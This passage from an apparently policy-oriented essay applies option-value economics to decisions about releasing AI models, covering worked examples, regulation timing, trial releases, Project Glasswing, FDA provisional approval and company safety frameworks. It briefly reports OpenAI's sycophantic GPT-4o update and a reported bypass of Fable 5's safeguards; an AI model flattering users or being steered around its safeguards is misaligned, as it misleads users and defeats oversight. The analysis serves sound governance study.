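| 10% | 40.5 | 9.1% |
| 19% | 45 | 5% |
| 50% | 60.5 | 2% |
| 100% | 85.5 | 1% |

The last column shows how much the prospect of a good test lowers the decision threshold. A committee that can wait gains only 10 by releasing a safe model today, rather than 100, because only 10 would be lost by waiting. It must weigh this smaller gain against the same loss of 1,000.

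Waiting can also be better than a permanent refusal. At a 12% chance of harm, releasing the model now is worth −32, so a committee using the threshold formula would refuse. Waiting for the perfect test is worth 0.88 × 90 = 79.2, which the committee would lose if its refusal were permanent.

If the developer could recall the model soon enough to keep the loss below 190, releasing now would be worth more than 95 − 9.5 = 85.5, and would be better than waiting even for a perfect test. OpenAI's quick rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that an early recall can limit the harm from some faults. But recalling a model would not contain a leaked pathogen design, and a developer cannot recall published weights.

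The committee can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop testing. Suppose each test catches half of the unsafe models that passed the earlier tests, and each reduces the benefit by another 10 units. After the model passes one test, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 5% to about 2.6%. A second test would prevent 12.8 in expected losses but lose 9.7 in expected benefits, so it is worth doing. If the model passes that test too, the probability falls to about 1.3%. A third test would prevent 6.5 in expected losses but lose 9.9 in expected benefits, so the committee should release the model.

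### Forests, highways and factories

Economists first developed this argument for decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it, when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the area is worth. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher admitted that generations of analysts, including himself, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

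An example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows how ignoring the option to wait can lead to the wrong choice. A planner can clear a forest for farming now, for a guaranteed gain of 200, or keep it and find out later how valuable it is. Keeping it permanently will be worth a total of 320 if it contains useful genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, keeping the forest permanently is worth 190 on average, so an analyst who compared only that with clearing now would choose to clear. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, for an average of 230.

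In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry analysed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) develops the corresponding theory for companies. In Fisher's simple version, a company can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever and cannot be resold. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year on the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the sales of a factory built today are worth $2,200 on average, which leaves a profit of $600. A company that waits a year will build only if the price rises, and the option to wait is worth about $773 today.

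Dixit and Pindyck compared an opportunity to invest to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so they counted the lost option as part of the cost of investing. A committee deciding whether to release an AI system should likewise count the lost option to wait as a reason against release.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the environmental and financial theories, which Fisher had concluded were equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting. In the release example, learning from a perfect test is worth 50 and the delay loses 9.5, so the net gain from waiting is 40.5. A committee that quoted only the 50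 would overstate the case for delay.

Neither measure depends on risk aversion. The committee in the example gives a unit of loss the same weight as a unit of gain, and it still does better by waiting. Environmental economists also use "option value" for an older idea that does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.

A risk-averse committee might treat the loss of 1,000 as if it were 2,000. Releasing would then be worth 95 − 100 = −5, and the committee would reject the release. Weighting the loss this way could be reasonable, but it gives no reason to wait unless the committee expects to learn something. Someone who wants a delay should be able to name a possible finding that would change the committee's decision.

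### What a delay must deliver

Waiting helps only if information arrives in the meantime, and time alone does not always bring it. If the committee held the model back without testing it and then released it anyway, the result would be worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, less than releasing at once. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, distinguishes a company that waits from one that pays for a small trial. Both can still decide later, but only the company that runs the trial learns how the technology works in its own organisation. Similarly, some facts about a model emerge only when people use it, which is an argument for a limited release.

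The committee must also be able to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. The decider needs a credible right to choose later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision to make at the end. Moonshot's eleven days of hosted access to Kimi K3 had option value only if some finding would have led the company to keep the weights private. If the company had already ruled that out, the government test results published during those days could not improve its decision, though they could still inform other people.

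Finally, the benefit lost to delay must be smaller than the value of the information. In the worked example with a perfect test, waiting is better than releasing now if it loses less than about 53 of the 100 units of benefit. The sepsis model could save 50 lives a month, so a long delay could easily exceed that limit. If the delay lost 60 units, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 40 = 38 units, which is less than the value of releasing now, so the committee should not wait. Competition can also increase the losses from delay, at least for the developer.

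### When more learning favours acting sooner

It seems natural that a committee should hold back more when it expects to learn more. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when this is true. In the model, someone makes a choice, receives information, and then makes a second choice before finding out the truth. Epstein asks how the first choice should change if the information will be better but today's uncertainty is the same.

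If the first choice is all or nothing and permanent, better information never makes acting now more attractive. In the worked example, releasing the model now is worth 45 however good the test is, because once the committee publishes the weights, it has no later decision that the test could improve. The value of waiting rises from 35.5 to 85.5 as the test gets better.

Many choices, however, are matters of degree. Epstein describes a planner who can pave any share of a piece of farmland now and more of it later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The prospect of better information still favours caution here, so the planner should pave less at first. The effect on saving is less clear. Spending is irreversible too, so someone who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to keep more money available. But better information also leads to better investments, so that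 person can expect to be richer later and afford to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the more risk-averse savers save less when they expect better information.

The value of committing a little more today depends on what the decider will believe later, and better information tends to push those later beliefs further towards one answer or the other. Under Epstein's general condition, the decider should commit less today if this spread in beliefs lowers the average value of the extra commitment, and more if it raises it.

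*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that better information favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised. It also gives a condition that is easier to apply: information must be worth more to someone with more flexibility. A committee deciding how many people should get a model first can ask whether starting with fewer users would make the next test result more useful to it.

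The prospect of learning more can even favour releasing a hosted model immediately, because the developer can still act on what it learns after release. Suppose better monitoring would reveal a fault early enough to cut the loss from 1,000 to 150. Releasing now would be worth 95 − 7.5 = 87.5, slightly more than waiting for the perfect test. This argument does not apply to a model whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe.

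### Regulation also has costs that nobody can recover

A government that wants to restrict releases also faces a timing problem. In *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (2000), Pindyck points out that environmental rules involve two kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment. But pollution that builds up in the meantime may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early.

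Pindyck's 1998 draft considers a pollutant that disperses slowly, at 2% a year. A policy of ending all emissions would cost $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, but that figure could rise or fall unpredictably. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would support the policy once the harm reached $16 a ton. At $20, the policy's benefits exceed its costs by about $500 million. But the option to adopt it later is worth about $780 million, so the government should wait until the harm reaches $32 a ton.

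Doubling the uncertainty raises that trigger to almost $60. The trigger is lower for a pollutant that disperses more slowly, because each year of delay leaves more lasting damage. In these models, greater uncertainty always favours delay, because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. Pindyck acknowledges that treating every cost of the policy as unrecoverable may be extreme.

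The same asymmetry applies to publishing weights, which also commits society to possible costs over a long period, but in that case it favours delaying release. Pindyck's reasoning can therefore support both waiting to regulate and waiting to release.

These two kinds of waiting can conflict. If a government waits five years to decide whether it needs a rule on open-weight models, developers may publish dozens of these models in the meantime. No later rule can recall those copies, so the delay leaves the government with fewer options. It could preserve more of them with a temporary requirement that places little burden on developers, such as a month's notice before publication. A permanent licensing system is harder to reverse because companies reorganise their work to comply with it and officials build careers around it.

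### The same argument for opposite policies

Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against new AI laws in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay published that February by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The essay says that regulators hold a "regulatory real option" because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. It argues that a new law should therefore be good enough to justify giving up that flexibility. CGO's *Regulatory real options* adds that governments rarely repeal regulations, so adopting one resembles an irreversible investment.

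Rinehart argues that the United States can wait because it already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and powers to recall products. Rinehart concedes that companies dislike the uncertainty and often want clear rules, but warns that hasty state laws could make matters worse.

This is a good argument against detailed rules that rest on guesses, but it is weaker on severe harms. Rinehart says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detecting a danger helps only if someone can still stop it, and a product recall cannot retrieve published weights. Rinehart also assumes that useful information will arrive if legislators do nothing, although developers hold much of that information and may have no duty to share it.

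Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, begin from similar doubts about early regulation and reach a different conclusion. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later. Their case has four premises:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years;
- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them;
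- a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight;
- building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

They differ from Rinehart on the last premise. If a government needs three years to hire experts and set up secure testing, and it starts only when the danger is obvious, it cannot respond until three years later. In options terms, it has to pay for the experts and testing in advance to be able to choose later.

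Winter and Bullock propose reporting and transparency rules, followed by independent audits, as well as protection for employees who report serious risks. They also want more government testing, better pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and stronger security for model weights. Security affects release decisions because a developer can delay a dangerous model only while it controls the weights. If a foreign government has stolen them, delaying the public release won't stop that government from using the model.

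One argument for flexible rules is that fixed ones become outdated. The California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature could pass a new law.

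Winter and Bullock also apply option value to proposals that would stop American states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such ban, originally meant to last ten years, from a budget bill. Congress passes few laws, so it would have struggled to reverse the ban or replace the state rules with federal ones. They conclude that Congress should not override state laws until it knows which ones are harmful. A ban on regulation can be as hard to undo as regulation itself, which also limits Rinehart's argument.

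Critics may worry that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures provide information and expertise rather than power over companies, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could abuse them. The drawback is that a government could discover a danger and have no legal option to act on it.

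Their view of spending is harder to accept. They think almost no amount of money or political effort would be too much to keep options open, and that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost of a measure many times over. That depends on the size of the effect. A program with a 5% chance of slightly improving an agency's reports could still be a waste, especially if the same money and staff could do more good in a testing laboratory.

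Gibson and Tang, who favour caution, also use option theory. They treat AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives. The theory is compatible with any of these policies. The choice among them depends on how long it takes to build a regulator, how much the rules would cost, and how much irreversible harm could occur first.

### Patches and pivots

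AI companies make similar timing decisions for commercial reasons. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can update its product with either a patch or a pivot. A patch, such as a small retraining run or a price change, is cheap and easy to reverse, while a pivot, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse. The company observes the true state of its product, which changes partly at random, but outsiders learn about it only from the imperfect results the company publishes.

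In the model, the company does nothing while the product's state stays within a certain range. If the state falls to the bottom of the range, the company issues a patch. If it rises to the top, the company pivots. Either step moves the product to a new level, and the company waits again. Buyers adopt the product once their confidence in it passes a certain point. Buhai argues that the model explains why AI companies tend to go through long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional major releases.

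The model also predicts that a company will publish fewer test results and safety reports just before a major release, then many at once, and that patches will become more frequent after the release. It predicts that a company's debts will have little effect on when it issues patches but might distort the timing of a pivot. Buhai says that steady or rising publication before major releases would count against the theory. The paper explains how to check these predictions against release notes and test reports but does not do so.

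For a release committee, the main omission in Buhai's analysis is harm to other people. It measures welfare as the value of the company plus the gains of its buyers, so it leaves out the victims of a cyberattack. This omission can reverse the decision. Suppose, as before, that the developer collects 50 of the 100 in benefits and pays for 50 of the 1,000 in damage. Releasing now is worth 47.5 − 2.5 = 45 to the developer, the same as to society. Waiting for the perfect test is worth 0.95 × 45 = 42.75 to the developer, but 85.5 to society. The developer would therefore release at once, even though society would gain 40.5 from the delay.

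The model also defines reversibility narrowly, as how cheaply a new owner could redo the change after taking over the company. By that measure, a small update to an open-weight model could count as easy to reverse, although nobody could recall the copies. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals that might release first.

These omissions affect Buhai's policy advice. Buhai would let companies keep short quiet periods before major releases if they announce them in advance and do not all go quiet at once. In the model, this helps the company and hardly affects buyers. In practice, outside evaluators and regulators most need test results in the weeks before a major release, when they can still influence the decision. A company could stay quiet publicly and send them the results in confidence. Buhai also proposes certifying how quickly and cleanly a company can roll back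 a change. This fits a release committee's needs better, because a reliable rollback would make an early release of a hosted model worth considering.

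## Trial and limited releases

Some facts a committee needs may appear only once people use the model, as happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Waiting and testing before release will not reveal them. In a trial release, a developer gives the model to some users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. This produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot, but it exposes people to the risk. Economists who have modelled the problem disagree about whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to go slower or faster.

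### Slower adoption while the danger becomes clear

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage, with greater damage the more powerful the technology has become, and some industries cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

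In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. An industry should switch once its gain from the new technology exceeds its expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, so the industries that could do the least damage switch first. If half of the industries could not switch back, and the damage ranged from one to five times an industry's output, full adoption would take about 40 years for a technology that grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years for one that grows 1.8 points faster.

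A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. If the damage is smaller than what the industry produces with the technology, faster growth favours faster adoption.

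Companies in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax at the same rate for every industry would slow them down but not change the order in which they adopt, and the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give disinformation on social media as an example and suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage industries may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. A developer does something similar when it releases a model for general use but blocks requests about biology.

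The periods of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. More importantly, people in this model learn about the danger at the same speed whether one industry uses the technology or all do. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might itself teach people about the danger, but leave that possibility to later research.

### Faster adoption when only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the adoption of a potentially harmful technology over two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who use it, from zero if nobody does to certainty if everybody does.

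The committee refused to release the AI model with a 12% chance of being unsafe because the release was worth −32. It should approve the release if there are two equally long periods and the developer can withdraw the model completely after the first. In each period, the model gains 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe. Releasing it to everyone still loses 32 on average in the first period, but there is an 88% chance that it proves safe and gains another 100 in the second. That chance is worth 88, which brings the total value of the release to 56. By the same calculation, the committee should approve any model with a probability of harm below about 16.7%, compared with 9.1% when there was no later period in which to use what the release revealed.

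If the developer cannot withdraw the model, anyone exposed now will stay exposed. A committee that expects to learn more may therefore do better to hold some users back, even if it would otherwise have released the model to everyone. The prospect of learning can also justify starting with some users when the committee would otherwise have refused, if the risk is only slightly above the threshold. With the same numbers and a 9.5% chance of harm, the committee should start with about 48% of users, but at 12% it should not start at all.

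| Source of knowledge | Developer can withdraw the technology | Developer cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| **Use by the public** | Adopt faster | Go slower if the technology looks worthwhile, and possibly start small if it does not |
| **Laboratory tests** | No change | Go slower if the technology looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |

Laboratory tests are most informative when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Gans doubts that they work as well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a test might show that a chatbot makes school essays harder to grade but miss the better ways of learning that teachers and students develop later. Regulators who relied on that test could hold back a useful chatbot.

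### Trials that a regulator orders

Committees can usually approve a release to some users rather than all or none. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies how large a trial should be when the developer is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society and bears little of the harm. In the paper's model, the harm grows with the number of users, but a larger trial is more likely to reveal it, and the developer can withdraw the product afterwards.

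The best trial size depends on the ratio of the expected future benefit of learning the truth to the expected loss from each trial user. Suppose only a trial on the whole population would be certain to reveal the truth, and a trial on a quarter of it would have a 50% chance. If the ratio is 0.6, the best trial covers 9% of the population. A developer who ignores most of the harm might put the ratio at 1.2 and choose a trial covering 36%.

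Making the developer pay for the harm afterwards does not fully correct this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. An upfront tax could correct it only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and the developer would gain by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the number of users directly. If the risk is low, it should approve the product at once. Otherwise it should order a trial with a capped number of users, and then either allow a wide release or order a withdrawal. Britain's financial regulator has run a scheme of this kind since 2015, letting firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 other financial regulators have adopted the approach.

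In the model, this policy gives the best possible result, but the regulator must know how much a trial of each size would reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues also count red-teaming as a kind of trial, but for a release committee it is very different from a trial release because it exposes no members of the public to the AI system.

The three papers disagree mainly about where knowledge about a new technology comes from. If it comes with time, people should adopt the technology slowly. If it comes from use, they should adopt it faster, especially when they can reverse the decision. If a sample of users can provide it, they should run a trial. Each paper may be right about different harms from the same AI model. People will learn over time whether other developers' similar models have caused trouble, but they may learn only through use whether doctors come to rely too heavily on a model's advice.

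Each paper also assumes that the damage grows with the amount of use, so no single user can cause all of it. For AI, this assumption matters more than the papers' disagreement.

### A trial with a tenth of the users

The worked example shows how much depends on that assumption. The chance of harm is again 5%, and delaying the release to everyone by one period would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. This time, laboratory tests reveal nothing, but the developer can give the model to a tenth of its users for one period, after which everyone knows whether it is safe.

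If the model is safe, the trial users enjoy it a period earlier than the rest, so the total benefit is 91 rather than 90. If it is unsafe and the harm grows with the number of users, the trial causes a tenth of the full loss, or 100, and the developer then withdraws the model. The trial is worth

0.95 × 91 − 0.05 × 100 = 81.45

Now suppose that one user is enough to cause the whole loss, for example by obtaining a workable pathogen design. The trial then reveals the danger only by letting the disaster happen, and is worth

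0.95 × 91 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 36.45

| Decision | Harm grows with the number of users | One user can cause the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 45 | 45 |
| Trial with a tenth of users | 81.45 | 36.45 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then release | 35.5 | 35.5 |

At a 12% chance of harm, the trial is worth about 68 in the first case and −40 in the second. A trial therefore protects only against harms that grow with exposure or that the developer can prevent by choosing the users.

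The example's assumption that a tenth of the users reveal everything is optimistic. If the trial misses the fault, the developer releases an unsafe model to everyone. When harm grows with use, the trial must catch at least 19% of unsafe models to be better than an immediate full release. Under Gans's assumption, a trial with a tenth of the users would catch only 10% of unsafe models and be worth about 41. The best trial would then include about 60% of users and be worth about 53. A small trial is a good idea only if a few users are enough to reveal the problem.

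Restricting a trial to vetted users can prevent a harm that one malicious person could cause, but it also limits what the trial can reveal. Hospital staff who have passed a background check are unlikely to ask for a pathogen design, so their good behaviour shows little about what unvetted users would do with the model or whether its safeguards would stop misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

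When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to selected users and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting a problem.

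The model could also work out how to exploit such flaws, often without human help. Anthropic said in the system card that this ability would help attackers as well as defenders if everyone had it. It added that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive security work, and the partners were to use their head start on attackers to find and repair flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It predicted that many other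 AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

A head start like this can be valuable even if the developer learns nothing about whether general release would be safe. Suppose that in the worked example the partners' repairs halve the loss from an unsafe release, from 1,000 to 500. Limiting access for one period and then releasing the model to everyone is worth 0.95 × 91 − 0.05 × 500 = 61.45, compared with 45 for releasing it to everyone at once. The repairs need to reduce the loss by only about 17% to justify the delay.

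The repairs went more slowly than the discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly to allow time for repairs. The security company VulnCheck calculated that five months into the project, maintainers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That percentage understates progress because most of those findings had not yet reached Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. Of the 2,736 that had, maintainers had fixed about 7%. The total also seems to exclude flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Even so, a head start helps much less if most of the known flaws remain unfixed when it ends.

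### What critics said about Glasswing

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it suspicious that maintainers had repaired so few of them, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would have helped attackers. But outsiders had to rely largely on the company's account of whether the danger justified the restriction. External tests gave some independent support. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

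Others objected to the choice of partners. Madhavi Singh warned in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project might break American competition law. Google could repair its browser while smaller rivals could not, and CrowdStrike received a tool that smaller security firms lacked. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided who operated critical infrastructure. She suggested that the partners ask the Justice Department for an opinion on their plans, as medical suppliers did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the department answered quickly. Tech Brew reported a different complaint from Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, who wrote that contracts should not prevent anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

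The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing software. It concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. Its argument is strongest against a lasting restriction, because rivals will eventually publish similar models whatever Anthropic does. In April, Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that Glasswing was "really necessary" and that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up. Both want defenders to move quickly, but Stamos thought the restriction helped them do so.

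How the restriction ended is hard to assess from outside. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5, a version of a newer and more capable model, with added safeguards. Three days after the release, Amazon told the White House about a way around those safeguards, according to the Stimson Center. The Glasswing announcements had not named a test that the safeguards would have to pass, so readers had no way to judge what had changed between the statement and the release.

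The partners' work could not have shown whether the safeguards would withstand attack, because the partners were trusted defenders with no reason to attack them. Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. That is a sensible way to learn from real users when the dangerous model is too risky for a trial, though safeguards that work on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one.

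### Provisional drug approval

Since 1992 the US drug regulator, the FDA, has provisionally approved some drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or better. To get this "accelerated approval", a company only needs to show an effect that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. It must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. The scheme grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients could not wait years for final results.

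The follow-up trials often finish late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department looked at 104 accelerated approvals whose confirmatory trials were still incomplete and found that about a third had missed their planned completion date. A company that is already selling its drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales.

Withdrawal can be slow even after a clear failure. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. A large confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested this, and the agency did not complete the withdrawal until April 2023, after doctors had been prescribing the drug for 12 years. Approval had also made the trial harder to run, because few American women would accept a chance of receiving a placebo when they could get the drug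 from their doctor. The researchers recruited most participants in other countries.

Congress responded in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by simplifying the process for withdrawing that approval. A committee could adopt the first rule by refusing to start a provisional release until the monitoring is running.

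Emergency authorisation is easier to end. During a declared emergency, the FDA can allow a product that "may be effective" if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later, shortly after a large British trial found that the drug did not help such patients. The trial could give a clear answer because it assigned patients to treatments at random.

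Using a treatment on a large scale does not always show whether it works. Before the FDA authorised plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients as a treatment for the disease in August 2020, more than 70,000 American patients had already received it. Most of them received it through a programme with no untreated comparison group, so nobody could tell from their recovery rates whether the plasma had worked.

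### Approval only in research

Health economists have worked out when a health service should provide a new treatment only to patients in a study. *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* (Karl Claxton and colleagues, 2012) sets out the rule for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The report distinguishes four decisions: approve the treatment, approve it while research continues, approve it only for use in research, or reject it.

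A treatment that already looks worthwhile may still belong in the "only in research" group if general approval would make the research impossible, as it nearly did with Makena. It may also belong there if approval would involve large unrecoverable costs, such as equipment that hospitals would have to scrap if the treatment failed. The service should then compare the value of the evidence with the health that patients outside the study would lose by waiting.

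In the worked example, releasing the model to everyone was worth 45. If the model's harm grows with use, the trial is worth 81.45, so the committee should approve the model only for the trial. Research on a hosted model can often continue after general release, because the developer can still see how people use it and can withdraw it. Approval while research continues, the second of Claxton's options, may then be enough. Publishing the weights ends most of that research, because the developer cannot observe what people do with their own copies. It is also the kind of irrecoverable step that calls for caution under the rule. Open-weight models are therefore stronger candidates for a period of hosted use "only in research", provided that no single user could cause the whole loss.

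The rule burdens the people left out. In medicine, these are patients who might have benefited. Under Glasswing, they included small software firms that had to defend themselves without the model. Claxton and colleagues count such losses, but the decision can still seem unfair to people who cannot join the study.

### Conditions for a provisional release

Before it approves a trial, a committee should write down what it wants to learn and which results would change its decision. The question should be specific enough to determine the size of the trial, unlike "Is the model safe?" For example, if the committee asks whether more than 1 in 10,000 users receive dangerous medical advice, the rule of three gives a trial of about 30,000 users, with no such case among them, to rule that rate out. The question also determines who should take part. Glasswing's partners could show how quickly defenders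 repair software, but not how well safeguards withstand attackers. If the committee wants to know whether a model improves patients' health, it needs a comparison group, which the plasma programme lacked.

The developer must be able to see a trial's results while there is still time to act on them. For most questions, this means a trial cannot involve publishing the weights, and trials cannot be used to test for harms that users would conceal. People other than the developer must also see the monitoring results, because the developer may prefer to interpret them favourably. The committee can require that outside evaluators see the raw results, and that participants remain free to report dangers to the authorities, as Gottheimer wanted.

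A stopping rule states in advance which result will end the trial and who can end it. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a largely sympathetic commentary, notes that Glasswing had no binding authority to block a launch. Suppose harm grows with use, the trial reveals 40% of unsafe models, and the developer acts on only 40% of the bad results. The trial then stops 16% of unsafe models, which is below the 19% it needs to be better than releasing the model to everyone at once. A committee could strengthen the rule by having access end automatically when a named event occurs, so that the developer has to make the case for resuming. The opposite default helped Makena's maker, because the drug stayed on sale while the company argued.

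A provisional release also needs an end date, because a restriction continues to withhold benefits after it has stopped producing new information. In the worked example, keeping a model in its trial for another period after it has proved safe would lose about 9 units of benefit. Anthropic promised to report on Glasswing within 90 days and published an update after 45, but it did not say when the restriction would end. In October it moved the partners into a permanent programme with three levels of access. When a government asks for the limits, as the American government did with GPT-5.6, it should also set an end date.

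The committee must also decide what happens if the study has no results by its deadline. If access widens automatically, the developer gains by letting the study run late, as drug companies have done. If access ends automatically, the developer has a reason to finish on time, but users lose a model that may well be safe. The committee could instead keep the trial at its existing size for one short extension, and end access if the developer still has no results. Participants may come to depend on the model, so they would need to be told before joining that access could end.

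## Company release standards and the argument from rivals

Companies mostly set their own conditions for releasing models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on which models need stronger safeguards and who may approve their release. All three policies also allow the company to take its rivals' models into account, which could lower the standard for everyone.

### Three sets of rules

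The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out in April.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a stricter standard** | Ability to help make known or new chemical and biological weapons, to sabotage high-stakes work, or to automate research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | A "Critical Capability Level" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research, with lighter checks at some lower levels |
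| **What the company must show** | Why the benefits justify the risks, in a report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any much more capable model | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | That the added risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal "governance function" |
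| **If the company cannot show it** | A firm promise to delay only in certain situations involving competitors | No release, and at the Critical level no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No external release |

None of Anthropic's thresholds is about cyberattacks, which helps explain why its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the three companies states how likely such harm must be for it to refuse a release. A committee with a threshold of 9.1% could not tell whether OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk was stricter or more lenient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 review, objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify a level of assurance, and concluded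 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

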